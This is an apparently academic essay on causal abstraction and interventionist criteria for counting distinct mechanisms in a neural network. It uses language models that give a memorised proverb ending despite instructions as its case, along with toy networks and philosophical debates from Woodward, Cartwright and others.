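# Causal abstraction and the criteria for separate processes within one neural network

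## Instruction overrides and the question of how many processes produce them

Large language models sometimes give a familiar response when the user has explicitly asked for a different one. Researchers often describe this as a conflict inside the model between a process that produces the habitual answer and another that carries out the instruction, in which the first process determines the output. Taken literally, this description is a claim about how a single neural network works, and it may be true of some networks but not others.

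A simple example comes from Memo Trap, a set of 936 prompts. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) includes it among eleven tasks on which larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". Many models finish it with "fonder", as the proverb does. Crowd workers who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with the intended answer every time, so the wording of the task doesn't explain the errors. GPT-4 did worse than random guessing between the two endings.

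An *instruction override* occurs when a model gives its trained response although the prompt explicitly asks for a different one. The *trained response* is the output that training makes most likely for a cue when the prompt contains no contrary instruction. Here the cue is "Absence makes the heart grow" and the trained response is "fonder".

Models released after 2023 still override instructions. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on Memo Trap phrases that it completes in the usual way without an instruction. With the instruction added, it still gave the usual ending for about 67% of 624 items and the instructed ending for about 30%. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) describes a similar failure in a much stronger model, Claude-4-Opus-thinking, which divided a travel plan into segments although the prompt ruled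 that out. The Stroop task shows a word such as "red" in another colour and asks the subject to name that colour. In *CogBattery* (2026), models answered with the word itself on 37.6% of the conflicting trials, and humans did so on 4.2%. The gap was smaller in models with 27 billion parameters or more, so size seems to help on this task, whereas larger models had done worse on Memo Trap three years earlier.

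### Two descriptions of the same answer

One way to describe the "fonder" answer is that the network contains two processes. A *process*, which many philosophers of science call a "mechanism", is a part of a computation with its own inputs, intermediate variable and effect on the output. One process would take in the opening of the proverb and push towards "fonder", the other would take in the instruction and push towards "heavy", and the first push would have been larger.

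On the rival description, the network computes one function, and no processes compete within it. The function takes the whole prompt and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). For this prompt, it gives "fonder" the highest probability.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, states the two-process view outright. Rana asked the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with an obvious one-word answer, forbade that word, and attributes its failures to avoid the word to "two competing computational pressures". *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses similar wording for models that were told to report what a document says but corrected it instead, stating that a learned priority "overrides the instruction at the point of output generation". McKenzie and colleagues claim only that two sources of *information*, the text a model saw in training and the text in the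 prompt, can conflict. That is hardly in doubt, and it leaves the number of processes open, because a single function can depend on both sources.

The one-function view has the opposite weakness, because it is true of every network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that any input–output behaviour fits a causal model with just two variables, an input and an output that it causes. Even a network made of two separate halves would fit that model, so describing a network as one function doesn't refute the claim that it contains two processes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, call this kind of reply the "re-description fallacy", since saying that a model predicts tokens or multiplies matrices doesn't show how it is causally organised. The remaining question is whether the two-process description is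 also true.

### Why outputs cannot decide

For 2,500 prompts, Rana measured the probability $P_0$ of the obvious word before any prohibition. The model broke the prohibition in 5% of samples where $P_0$ was below 0.2 and in 44% where it was 0.8 or more. The instruction seems to fail more often when training favors the word more strongly, which can look like good evidence for a contest between two processes. But Rana also fits the whole trend with one formula, $p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$, and a network with no internal division could produce that curve. Here $p$ is the probability of a violation and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

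Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, found a subtler trace that appears even when the model answers correctly. In one of Wang's prompts, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to supply a word related to "doctor". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the log-probability of "forest" exceeded that of "hospital" by about 8.0. When the neutral word "class" replaced "doctor", the gap was about 16.8. The ordinary meaning of "doctor" therefore cut the instructed answer's lead by about half without changing which answer ranked first. The average effect went in this direction in all 11 model settings tested. This is good evidence that the trained association still affects the output when the model follows the instruction, but it doesn't show whether that influence travels by a separate route.

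Many different algorithms can compute the same function, which is a common reason for studying the insides of networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept this point but object to dismissing behavioural evidence because of it. They argue that edge cases and patterns of failure can be signatures of particular algorithms. They are right. For instance, a model that ended thousands of unfamiliar phrases as instructed could hardly be looking up a stored answer for each prompt. Behavioural evidence can rule out some candidate algorithms, but it can't distinguish between two that give the same output for every input, and such pairs are easy to build.

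### What there is to look at inside a network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of *layers*. Training fixes its weights, and the numbers it computes from a particular prompt are its *activations*. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds something. In the notation of Lou and colleagues, slightly simplified, a layer changes the stream $h_i$ at position $i$ in two steps:

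$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}(h_1,\dots,h_i), \qquad h_i' = \tilde h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h_i)$$

The *attention heads* produce the first term added. They bring in information from earlier positions, and they are the only way the word "heavy", near the start of the prompt, can affect what the network computes at the end. A feed-forward block (MLP), which processes each position separately, produces the second term.

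After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into *logits*, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. If the logit for "fonder" is $d$ higher than the logit for "heavy", "fonder" is $e^d$ times as likely, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 and a difference of 3 means about 20 to 1.

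A *causal model* is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from those of other variables. A neural network is already a causal model, with activations as the variables and weights that fix the functions. An *intervention* sets a variable, or replaces its function, from outside while the rest of the system runs as before. Geiger and colleagues remark that researchers can intervene on a network with a precision nobody has with brains or economies, and that in a sense we know all the low-level causal facts about a network from the start. People still lack a much smaller causal model that they can understand, and grounds for saying that the network implements it.

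Most of the evidence comes from four techniques. *Probing* means training a separate classifier to read some feature off the activations, such as whether the prompt contains an instruction. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and decoding the word from the ripples. A good enough decoder might recover the word even though the pond does nothing with it.

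*Ablation* disables a component to test whether the output depends on it. A large effect is more informative than no effect, because another component may perform the same function. Researchers have switched off many attention heads in trained models with little visible effect.

In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the network on one prompt while replacing some activation with its value from another prompt. (Interchange interventions, the core of the theory of causal abstraction, are the formal version.) This can show where in the network the difference between the two prompts affects the output. Rana ran prompts that forbade a word and replaced the residual stream at the final position with its value from the same prompt without the prohibition. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01. In layer 26, for prompts on which the model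 had obeyed, it raised the probability by 0.24. The increase in layer 27 was 0.38, but that is the last layer, where the replacement just restores the answer from the other run. So the effect of the prohibition appears late in the stream at that position. Because the patch replaces the entire stream there, the result doesn't show how many processes wrote to it.

*Steering* adds a fixed vector to a model's activations during a run. Lou and colleagues computed their vector from factual questions, as the average difference between activations with and without a passage that contradicts what the model has learned. They then applied it to Memo Trap, where it raised the share of instructed endings from 30% to 53% in one direction and the share of familiar endings from 67% to 75% in the other. The vector can therefore shift the choice, but Lou and colleagues regard it as "a useful control axis rather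 than a complete mechanism".

### Three toy networks with one table of outputs

The problem is easier to see in networks small enough to write out. Let $c = 1$ if the cue for the trained response is present and 0 if it is not. Let $r = 1$ if the prompt contains an instruction to depart from that response and 0 if it does not. The output $d$ is the logit of the trained response, "fonder", minus the logit of the instructed response, "heavy".

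**Network A** has two internal units, $h = 3c$ and $i = 2r$, and the output $d = h - i$.

**Network B** also has two units, $u = h + i$ and $v = h - i$, where $h$ and $i$ are the same quantities as before. In terms of the inputs, $u = 3c + 2r$ and $v = 3c - 2r$. The output is $d = v$.

**Network C** has four units, one for each combination of inputs. Each unit is 1 when its combination occurs and 0 otherwise. For example, the unit for $(1,1)$ can compute $\max(0,\, c + r - 1)$. The output weights are 0, 3, −2 and 1 for $(c,r)$ = (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1).

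| $c$ | $r$ | A: $h$, $i$ | B: $u$, $v$ | C: weight of the active unit | $d$ in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 2 | 2, −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3, 2 | 5, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the override, where the instruction cuts the trained response's lead from 3 to 1 but does not reverse it. Real failures are more varied. In Rana's data, about 40% of them fit this pattern: the prohibition clearly lowered the probability of the forbidden word, but not enough. In 27% the prohibition *raised* that probability, and in the remaining third it made little difference. The toy table represents the first group, which is the most tempting to describe as a contest.

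Which of the three networks contains two processes?

Network A looks like the simple case. One unit depends only on the cue, the other only on the instruction, and they enter the output with opposite signs. In B, each unit depends on both inputs, and only $v$ affects the output, so counting the units that affect the output gives one. Yet $(u+v)/2$ equals $h$ and $(u-v)/2$ equals $i$ on every input, so both quantities from A can be computed from B's units. Network C resembles a lookup table. Its output at $(1,1)$ is a stored 1, and no unit holds a 3 from which another subtracts 2. But $h$ still equals three times the sum of the activations of the two units that stand for $c = 1$.

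If a quantity counts as part of a network whenever someone can calculate it from the activations, all three networks contain two processes, and saying so adds very little to the table of outputs. If it does not count, someone has to explain why a single unit is a better part than a sum of units. That is difficult for real models because, as Geiger and colleagues stress, single neurons commonly help represent several concepts at once, and the meaningful quantities are often spread over many neurons.

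Trained networks raise the same difficulty. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An exhaustive search of its sub-networks found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be read as a circuit of logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. Whereas A, B and C are different networks that share one table, this was a single network, with every weight known, that supported thousands of incompatible accounts of how it worked. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in much larger networks, Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

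Williams and colleagues would not find this alarming, because they doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a division into parts by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for the purpose at hand. On that view, the number of processes in network B may depend on why someone is counting them. But a model can be *literally* in conflict over "fonder" only if it has at least two processes that exist whether or not an analyst finds it useful to distinguish them, and their existence alone would not establish a conflict.

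## Distinct mechanisms: independent alteration and shared parts

When a block slides down a ramp, gravity pulls it along the slope and friction holds it back. Its motion depends only on the difference between the two forces:

$$F = mg\sin\varphi - \mu N, \qquad N = mg\cos\varphi$$

Here $m$ is the mass of the block, $g$ the strength of gravity, $\varphi$ the angle of the ramp, $N$ the force pressing the block against the ramp and $\mu$ a measure of how strongly the two surfaces grip. The formula has the same shape as network A's, $d = h - i$, and raises the same doubt about why we should count two forces when an observer sees one block with one acceleration. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, answers that each force can change without the other. Greasing the ramp lowers $\mu$ without changing the pull of gravity. Moving the ramp to a place with weaker gravity reduces that pull, but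 friction is still $\mu$ times $N$.

### Changing one equation at a time

This answer comes from *interventionism*, an account of causation on which "X causes Y" means that some intervention on X would change Y. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, requires that the intervention be the only source of the change in X, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with Y's other causes. These conditions explain why a falling barometer reading doesn't cause a storm. The two reliably occur together because a drop in air pressure causes both, but turning the dial by hand doesn't bring a storm.

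Woodward counts a generalisation as causal if it is *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions. For example, a formula for how water and fertiliser affect a plant's height can be causal even if it holds only for ordinary amounts of each and fails at 1000°C.

Invariance shows that there is a causal relation but not how many mechanisms are involved, so Woodward adds a further condition. Suppose the plant's height is $a_1 W + a_2 F + U$, where $W$ is water, $F$ is fertiliser and $U$ covers everything else. If water and fertiliser work through different mechanisms, it should be possible to change $a_1$ without changing $a_2$, by interfering with whatever lets water affect growth. The general property is *independent alterability*, which most of the literature calls modularity.

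It can be stated for any causal model whose equations have this form, where the $u$'s are outside influences:

$$x_1 = u_1, \qquad x_2 = f_2(x_1) + u_2, \qquad \dots, \qquad x_m = f_m(x_1,\dots,x_{m-1}) + u_m$$

As Nancy Cartwright states the requirement in *Causation*, it must be possible, for any $n$, to replace the equation for $x_n$ with $x_n = X$, where $X$ is a fixed value, while all the other equations still hold. She is the best-known critic of the idea that every causal system meets this requirement. A gentler replacement is more useful for counting mechanisms. This test weakens $f_n$ and checks that the other functions are unchanged, then weakens the others and checks that $f_n$ is unchanged.

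When one mechanism is altered, the function describing another must stay the same, but its values may change. Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, illustrates this with a contraption in which a string releases a toy bus, which then knocks a ball off a platform. If someone cuts the string, the ball doesn't fall, but that step is intact because the bus would still knock the ball off if someone pushed it down the ramp. Similarly, weaker gravity reduces the friction on the sliding block by reducing $N$, but doesn't change the rule $\mu N$. The equations don't have to be additive. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen, so the two causes interact, yet soaking the match changes that relation without changing how a lit match starts a fire.

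Independent alterability promises to separate models that no observation could. Woodward's example from 1997 has two variables that influence each other:

$$X_3 = b_{31}X_1 + b_{34}X_4 + U, \qquad X_4 = b_{42}X_2 + b_{43}X_3 + V$$

A second model fits the same statistics without any influence between $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$X_3 = a_{31}X_1 + a_{32}X_2 + U', \qquad X_4 = a_{41}X_1 + a_{42}X_2 + V'$$

Solving the first pair of equations gives $a_{31} = b_{31}/\Delta$, $a_{32} = b_{34}b_{42}/\Delta$, $a_{41} = b_{43}b_{31}/\Delta$ and $a_{42} = b_{42}/\Delta$, with $\Delta = 1 - b_{34}b_{43}$. If the first model is the true one, changing $b_{34}$ alone changes $\Delta$ and therefore all four $a$'s, so the second model's coefficients do not change separately. Woodward concludes that at most one of the models that fit the same observations can pass this test. If that carried over to networks A, B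 and C, the test would settle a question that their shared table of outputs could not.

Biologists reason this way. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes when lactose is present. In Jacob and Monod's model, which Woodward discussed in 2002, a repressor protein normally blocks the genes for these enzymes, and a substance formed from lactose disables the repressor. On a rival model, lactose would switch the genes on directly. Mutants that can't make the repressor produce the enzymes whether or not lactose is there, which Jacob and Monod's model predicts and the rival doesn't. The inference holds only if the mutation leaves the enzyme genes working as before. Woodward thought psychology had much less evidence of this kind, so its standard box-and-arrow diagrams were open to doubt as descriptions of real mechanisms. Rana's two competing "pressures" are boxes of this kind and are open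 to the same doubt.

### Toasters, carburettors and the definition of causation

In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) argues that many ordinary causal systems fail the requirement. When a toaster pops, a lever moves the rack that holds the bread, and the same movement breaks the electrical circuit. Bolts join the rack to the lever, so the rack moves whenever the lever does. The lever surely causes the rack to move, but nothing else in the toaster could move the rack independently of the lever.

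Daniel Hausman, Woodward's co-author on this subject, had argued that two effects are unlikely to share all their causes, since each also depends on helping conditions of its own. The bolts seem to be such a condition. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes the object this kind of toaster. They explain why the law linking lever and rack holds, but are not among the causes it relates. She may be right about the word "cause", but undoing the bolts would still break the link between lever and rack without affecting the circuit.

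The carburettor in *Causation* is a harder case. It mixes petrol into the air on its way to an engine. Let $G$ be the petrol in the chamber, $P$ the pumped petrol, $A$ the airflow, $E$ the petrol leaving a part called the emulsion tube, $T$ the petrol inside that tube, $p$ the air pressure, $s$ the suction of the pistons and $\theta$ the throttle setting. Slightly simplified, Cartwright's equations are:

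$$G = f(A;\alpha)\,P + \alpha' E, \quad A = g(p;\beta), \quad E = k(T,p;\gamma), \quad p = j(s,\theta;\sigma)$$

All five Greek parameters depend on the geometry of the chamber. Suppose an engineer wants more petrol to reach the engine and widens the narrow passage it flows through. The wider passage lets more petrol through, but it also affects the drop in air pressure that sucks petrol out of the nozzle. The engineer has therefore changed several laws instead of the intended one, and the attempt will probably backfire. Cartwright adds that designers want causal connections to share parts, because a separate part for each would waste space and material.

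A defender of the criterion could point out that a blockage in the emulsion tube would set $E$ to zero without changing the chamber's shape. So a crude change, replacing a law with a constant, may be possible even here. But it may not be possible to retune $k$ while $g$ and $j$ stay fixed if the only way to retune it is to reshape the chamber.

Cartwright also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, under a cover that nobody can pierce without disturbing every stage inside at once. If independent alterability were part of causation, then either nobody could build this device or its stages would not cause one another, and neither conclusion is believable.

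Much of the later exchange concerned a related principle, the *causal Markov condition*. Roughly, it holds that once a variable's direct causes are given, only its effects carry further information about it. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argued that anyone who thinks causes are means of manipulating their effects must accept this condition. Cartwright (2002) attacked their argument in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two*. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded that the criticism had exposed gaps. They rebuilt their central argument and disputed the claim that the condition typically fails when a cause produces by-products by chance. They wrote that some of Cartwright's other objections had not persuaded them, but they limited their reply to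 those two tasks. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, answered that their proof was invalid. On this reading, its premise is that a relation which passes a certain test is causal, not that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Even if the proof is valid, it does not make the carburettor's laws separately adjustable.

Peter Menzies proposed that a mechanism is a series of independently alterable equations leading from an input to an output. Cartwright's *Can Structural Equations Explain How Mechanisms Explain?* tests this proposal on a pencil sharpener by the cartoonist Rube Goldberg. A flying kite pulls open a door, moths escape through it and eat a flannel shirt, and many steps later a woodpecker sharpens the pencil. With one equation for each step, anyone can work out that the pencil will stay blunt if somebody holds the door shut. But an indefinite number of machines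 with different parts would satisfy the same equations, and when a pulley splits, only someone who knows the parts can find the fault. Cartwright therefore distinguishes the arrangement of parts from the regularities it produces, and calls Menzies's and Woodward's requirement of independent alterability "far too strong".

The same paper describes a different property that only some machines have: the effect of each cause depends on a separate part. The designers of American wartime radar apparently wanted this because crews in isolated places would have to repair the sets.

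Independent alterability fails as a definition of causation, as the carburettor shows, but Cartwright would keep it for systems that have it. The carburettor is not a counterexample to using independent alterability to *count* mechanisms. On Cartwright's own account, one physical design supports several causal connections in the carburettor, whereas a circuit board has a distinct mechanism for each. The test therefore gives the right result when it does not separate the carburettor's four laws into four mechanisms. Similarly, the cue and the instruction can both cause a language model's output without acting through two processes. If no intervention changes one supposed process without changing the other, there is no good reason to count them as two.

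Woodward (2013) takes a similarly modest view of modularity, treating it as a matter of degree, relative to a class of changes, and as a feature of how someone represents a system. In one of the paper's examples, knocking out one gene in a hypothetical network reorganises the links among the others. Woodward regards such a system as less like a machine but does not deny that it has causes.

### Weakening the habit in networks A and C

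Replacing $h = 3c$ with $h = c$ weakens the habit in network A. Network C has no unit for the habit, so the experimenter has to change the output weights instead. The table gives $d$, the lead of "fonder" over "heavy", before and after some changes.

| $c$ | $r$ | Original A and C | A with $h = c$ | C with the weight 1 changed to −1 | C with 3 changed to 1 and 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
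| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A single change in A lowers the lead of "fonder" by 2, both with the instruction and without it. The instruction still lowers the lead by 2, with or without the cue. A also passes the reverse test, since setting $i = 4r$ strengthens the instruction's effect in both rows where it occurs and leaves the cue-only row at 3.

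Changing one weight in C also ends the override, since "heavy" now leads by 1 in the bottom row. But without an instruction, the habit is as strong as before. The change has also altered both supposed contributions. With the instruction present, the cue now adds 1 instead of 3, and with the cue present, the instruction now subtracts 4 instead of 2. Woodward takes this kind of entanglement as a sign that the decomposition is wrong. To weaken the habit in C as it was weakened in A, the experimenter has to change two weights together by the same amount.

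Does that matter, when nothing stops an experimenter from changing two weights together? Call C's weights for the last three rows $w_{10}$, $w_{01}$ and $w_{11}$, keep the first at 0, and define

$$a = w_{10}, \qquad b = -w_{01}, \qquad e = w_{11} - w_{10} - w_{01}$$

The output is then $d = ac - br + e\,cr$, with $a = 3$, $b = 2$ and $e = 0$. These three numbers describe the network as completely as the three weights do, and each can take any value while the other two stay fixed. Changing $a$ alone weakens only the habit. Network C therefore has a separately adjustable habit and instruction when it is described by $a$, $b$ and $e$, but not when it is described by single weights.

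Woodward's claim that at most one model can pass depends on some agreement about what counts as a single change. In biology, the available mutations and drugs partly settle this. In a neural network, researchers can change any weight or combination of weights, and any invertible transformation of the weights gives a new set of numbers that can also be varied one at a time.

The choice of output also matters. Suppose the experimenter measures the probability of "fonder" against "heavy" rather than the logits. In the original A, the instruction lowers this probability from about 0.95 to 0.73, a drop of 0.22. After the change to $h = c$, it lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27, a drop of 0.46. The second drop is about twice as large only because the logistic function is steeper in the middle. The equation for $i$ is unchanged, but the experimenter could wrongly conclude that weakening the habit made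 the instruction more powerful.

One difference between A and C doesn't depend on these choices. In A, the cue's effect on $d$ never depends on the instruction, however much the strengths of the existing connections change, because no connection lets the two interact. In C, the two effects are independent only because the last weight happens to equal 3 − 2, and almost any disturbance would end that independence. Describing C as habit minus instruction is correct but fragile. The same description of A is much better by Woodward's standard of stability over a range of changes. This distinction is less helpful for a transformer, where nearly every component can respond non-linearly to both the cue and the instruction.

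Whether two mechanisms count as distinct therefore depends on the set of variables and the class of changes, so it matters where those come from. An experimenter who tries many recalculations of the weights and keeps the one in which habit and instruction are separate learns little. The experimenter learns more by fixing the variables first and then testing whether they stay separate on new prompts, or when the network changes for other reasons, such as further training.

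Two effects that can be adjusted separately may still not be separate processes, as network B shows. Its output is the unit $v = 3c - 2r$. Reducing the weight from $c$ to $v$ from 3 to 1 produces exactly the outputs of the altered A, so the two effects can be adjusted separately even though one unit carries both. Woodward's plant formula has the same structure, since water and fertiliser have separate coefficients in one equation, and Woodward would count two mechanisms. But by the definition adopted at the start, a process also needs its own intermediate variable. The sums $(u+v)/2$ and $(u-v)/2$ could be those variables if re-described activations count. After the weight change, however, they equal $2c$ and $c + 2r$, so the sum that stood for the instruction now also depends on the cue. To keep it independent of the cue, the experimenter must change the weights from $c$ to both units.

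### Which components belong to a process

Alteration tests assume that we can identify what each process consists of. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, introduces this problem with a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. Many of the worm's cells are active at that moment, and the problem is to determine which of them are part of the mechanism for backing up.

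Carl Craver's 2007 criterion for what belongs to a mechanism is *mutual manipulability*. A component's activity belongs to a mechanism if the component is part of the system, some ideal intervention on its activity would change what the whole does, and some ideal intervention on what the whole does would change its activity. For example, an experimenter might silence a neuron in a worm to see whether the worm still backs up, then make the worm back up to see whether the neuron responds. Language model researchers do similar tests when they ablate an attention head or compare its activations on prompts that do and don't trigger a behaviour.

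Baumgartner and Gebharter objected in 2016 that the half of the criterion that starts from the whole can't be satisfied. Interventionism requires that an intervention on X affect Y only through X. But the worm's backing up consists of what its neurons and muscles do, so whatever changes the backing up must also change some of them directly. Philosophers call such an intervention "fat-handed". In network C, for example, if the habit is $h = 3(n_{10} + n_{11})$, where $n_{10}$ and $n_{11}$ are the activations of the two units for $c = 1$, then $h$ can't change unless at least one of those units changes. The change in the unit is then part of the change in $h$, so it can't be an effect of it. The objection doesn't apply to the other half of the criterion, since silencing a neuron may well be a proper intervention on a part.

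Woodward proposed in 2015 to relax the definition, so that an intervention on a whole may also change the things that make it up. In the comments on Piccinini's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Beate Krickel points out that this is circular, because an experimenter must already know what the parts are to know which changes the relaxed definition permits. Piccinini thinks the objection doesn't apply, because Craver had defined a notion of ideal intervention specially for parts and wholes. Krickel doubts that Craver's definition avoids the difficulty. Piccinini also suggests a simpler reading of the experiments, on which the experimenter acts on the input to the whole and the effects then spread through the components. This reading does describe what experimenters do. For example, they make a worm back up by touching its head, not by setting the behavior directly.

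Two later repairs change the criterion further. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020) look for interventions that change a part and the whole simultaneously, and that directly change at most one activity at each lower level. Kistler objects that this doesn't suit mechanisms whose parts work in a chain or in parallel. A transformer has both, since its layers form a chain and the heads within each layer work in parallel. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) drop the intervention on the whole and count a component as part of a mechanism if it lies causally between the mechanism's input and output. Kistler objects that this abolishes levels and leaves only chains of activities at some fundamental level that may not exist. He proposes instead building a separate causal model for each candidate part, from experiments that alter or measure it, and then merging these models using facts about where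 and when things happen.

Causal betweenness seems the most usable of these for neural networks. The worry about a fundamental level matters little there, because the activations and weights give the computation a lowest level, and every connection between them can be inspected. A unit lies between the cue and the output if changing the cue changes the unit and changing the unit changes the output.

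In network A, this assigns $h$ to the cue and $i$ to the instruction, with no overlap. In B, both routes pass through $v$, and $u$ belongs to neither because it doesn't affect the output. In C, adding the cue switches one unit off and another on if the prompt already has the instruction, and switches on a third if it doesn't. All three units affect the output, and the route from the instruction runs through the same three. If C contains a habit process and an instruction process, they therefore have exactly the same components.

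### Two processes with parts in common

Overlap alone can't stop two mechanisms from being distinct, although having identical components seems to. Gravity and friction act on the same block on the same ramp, and $g$ affects the size of both forces. They still count as two because $\mu$ appears only in the friction law, and because the pull along the slope can change while friction remains $\mu N$. The two units in A also share a part, since both feed the same output.

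We can compare the effects of the cue and the instruction in this way by listing the weights each depends on. In A, the cue's effect depends on the weight that makes $h$ equal $3c$, and the instruction's effect depends on the weight that makes $i$ equal $2r$, so each effect depends on a weight that the other does not. In C, where $w_{00}$ is the weight that is currently 0, the cue's effect is $w_{10} - w_{00}$ without the instruction and $w_{11} - w_{01}$ with it. The instruction's effect is $w_{01} - w_{00}$ without the cue and $w_{11} - w_{10}$ with it. Both effects depend on all four weights, so no weight belongs to one effect alone.

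Two processes can therefore share components and still be distinct, provided that each also depends on something the other does not, and that changing it leaves the other's function unchanged. The unshared part may be a connection, as in B, where the two effects share their only relevant unit but depend on different weights leading into it. The overlap can also be large. If sharing a component made two processes one, no transformer could contain more than one process, because every component writes to the same residual stream.

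Sharing does make the evidence harder to interpret. If a head serves both processes, switching it off will disturb both, and the result will look the same as if the network had a single process. There is little reason to expect a trained model to resemble the radar sets, because ordinary training rewards correct predictions and not ease of repair. A component that does several jobs may therefore suit a network as well as it suits a carburettor.

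To show that the "fonder" answer involves two processes, an experimenter would have to find one change that weakens the proverb's influence by a similar amount with and without the instruction, but doesn't alter the instruction's own effect. They would also have to find a second change that weakens the instruction's effect but doesn't alter the proverb's influence. Neither test is well defined until someone has specified what each process is supposed to compute and which activations are supposed to carry it.

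## Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more complicated one. To apply it to a network, a researcher writes the algorithm that the network is supposed to carry out as a small causal model, the *high-level model*, which specifies what each process computes. The researcher must also state which of the network's activations carry each variable in the high-level model.

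For instruction overrides, the two-process hypothesis is a very small high-level model with inputs $c$ and $r$, intermediate variables $h = 3c$ and $i = 2r$, and output $d = h - i$. These are the equations of network A, but here they are a hypothesis that could also be true of B, C or a language model. The hypothesis is true of a network if interventions on the network and matching interventions on the high-level model have matching effects. Most of the theory is about what "matching" means.

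### When two levels of description agree

The basic definition comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. They had in mind systems like a litre of gas, which a physicist can describe by the motions of about $10^{22}$ molecules or by its temperature and pressure. Let $L$ be the detailed model and $H$ the simple one. The definition uses two maps. The map $\tau$ translates a complete state of $L$ into a state of $H$, as when someone computes a temperature from the motions of molecules. The map $\omega$ translates each allowed intervention on $L$ into an intervention on $H$. Then $H$ is an *exact transformation* of $L$ if, for every allowed intervention $I$,

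$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_I)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(I)})$$

$L_I$ is the detailed model after the intervention, and $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the resulting values of all the variables. The left side comes from intervening on the detailed model and translating the result, while the right side comes from translating the intervention and running the simple model. If the two sides always agree, anyone who cares only about temperature and pressure can use the simple model and ignore the molecules.

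Rubenstein and colleagues add two conditions on $\omega$. Every intervention allowed on $H$ must correspond to at least one on $L$, so that $H$ describes only changes that someone could bring about. $\omega$ must also preserve order. For example, removing one of two light bulbs is part of removing both, so the translation of the smaller change must be part of the translation of the larger one.

This definition rules out some variables that look reasonable. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased the disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. Rubenstein and colleagues point out that the total is a sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, and no equation from the total to the disease can fit both. In network A, the sum $h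 + i$ would likewise be a bad high-level variable, because raising it through $h$ favours "fonder" while raising it through $i$ favours "heavy".

The definition leaves open which interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, proposed stricter relations partly for this reason. According to *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), they objected that probabilities and a limited set of interventions can both hide large differences between models. For a network whose activations follow from its input, the limited set matters much more than the probabilities. If an experimenter may only choose the inputs and look at the output, the condition requires only the same output for each input, and A, B and C all satisfy it.

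### Groups of neurons as variables

The strictest relation that Beckers and Halpern define is *constructive abstraction*, which they call "the cleanest and arguably easiest to use". Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The researcher sorts the network's units into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a leftover group for units that correspond to none. For each variable $X$, a function $\pi_X$ maps the activations of its group to a value of $X$. Together, these functions determine $\tau$ and $\omega$, and the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if the equation above holds for them.

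*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction "perhaps the paradigmatic" form of causal abstraction. A weaker relation, *strong abstraction*, requires every high-level intervention to have a counterpart in the detailed model but doesn't require a separate group for each high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are also constructive under a few technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive.

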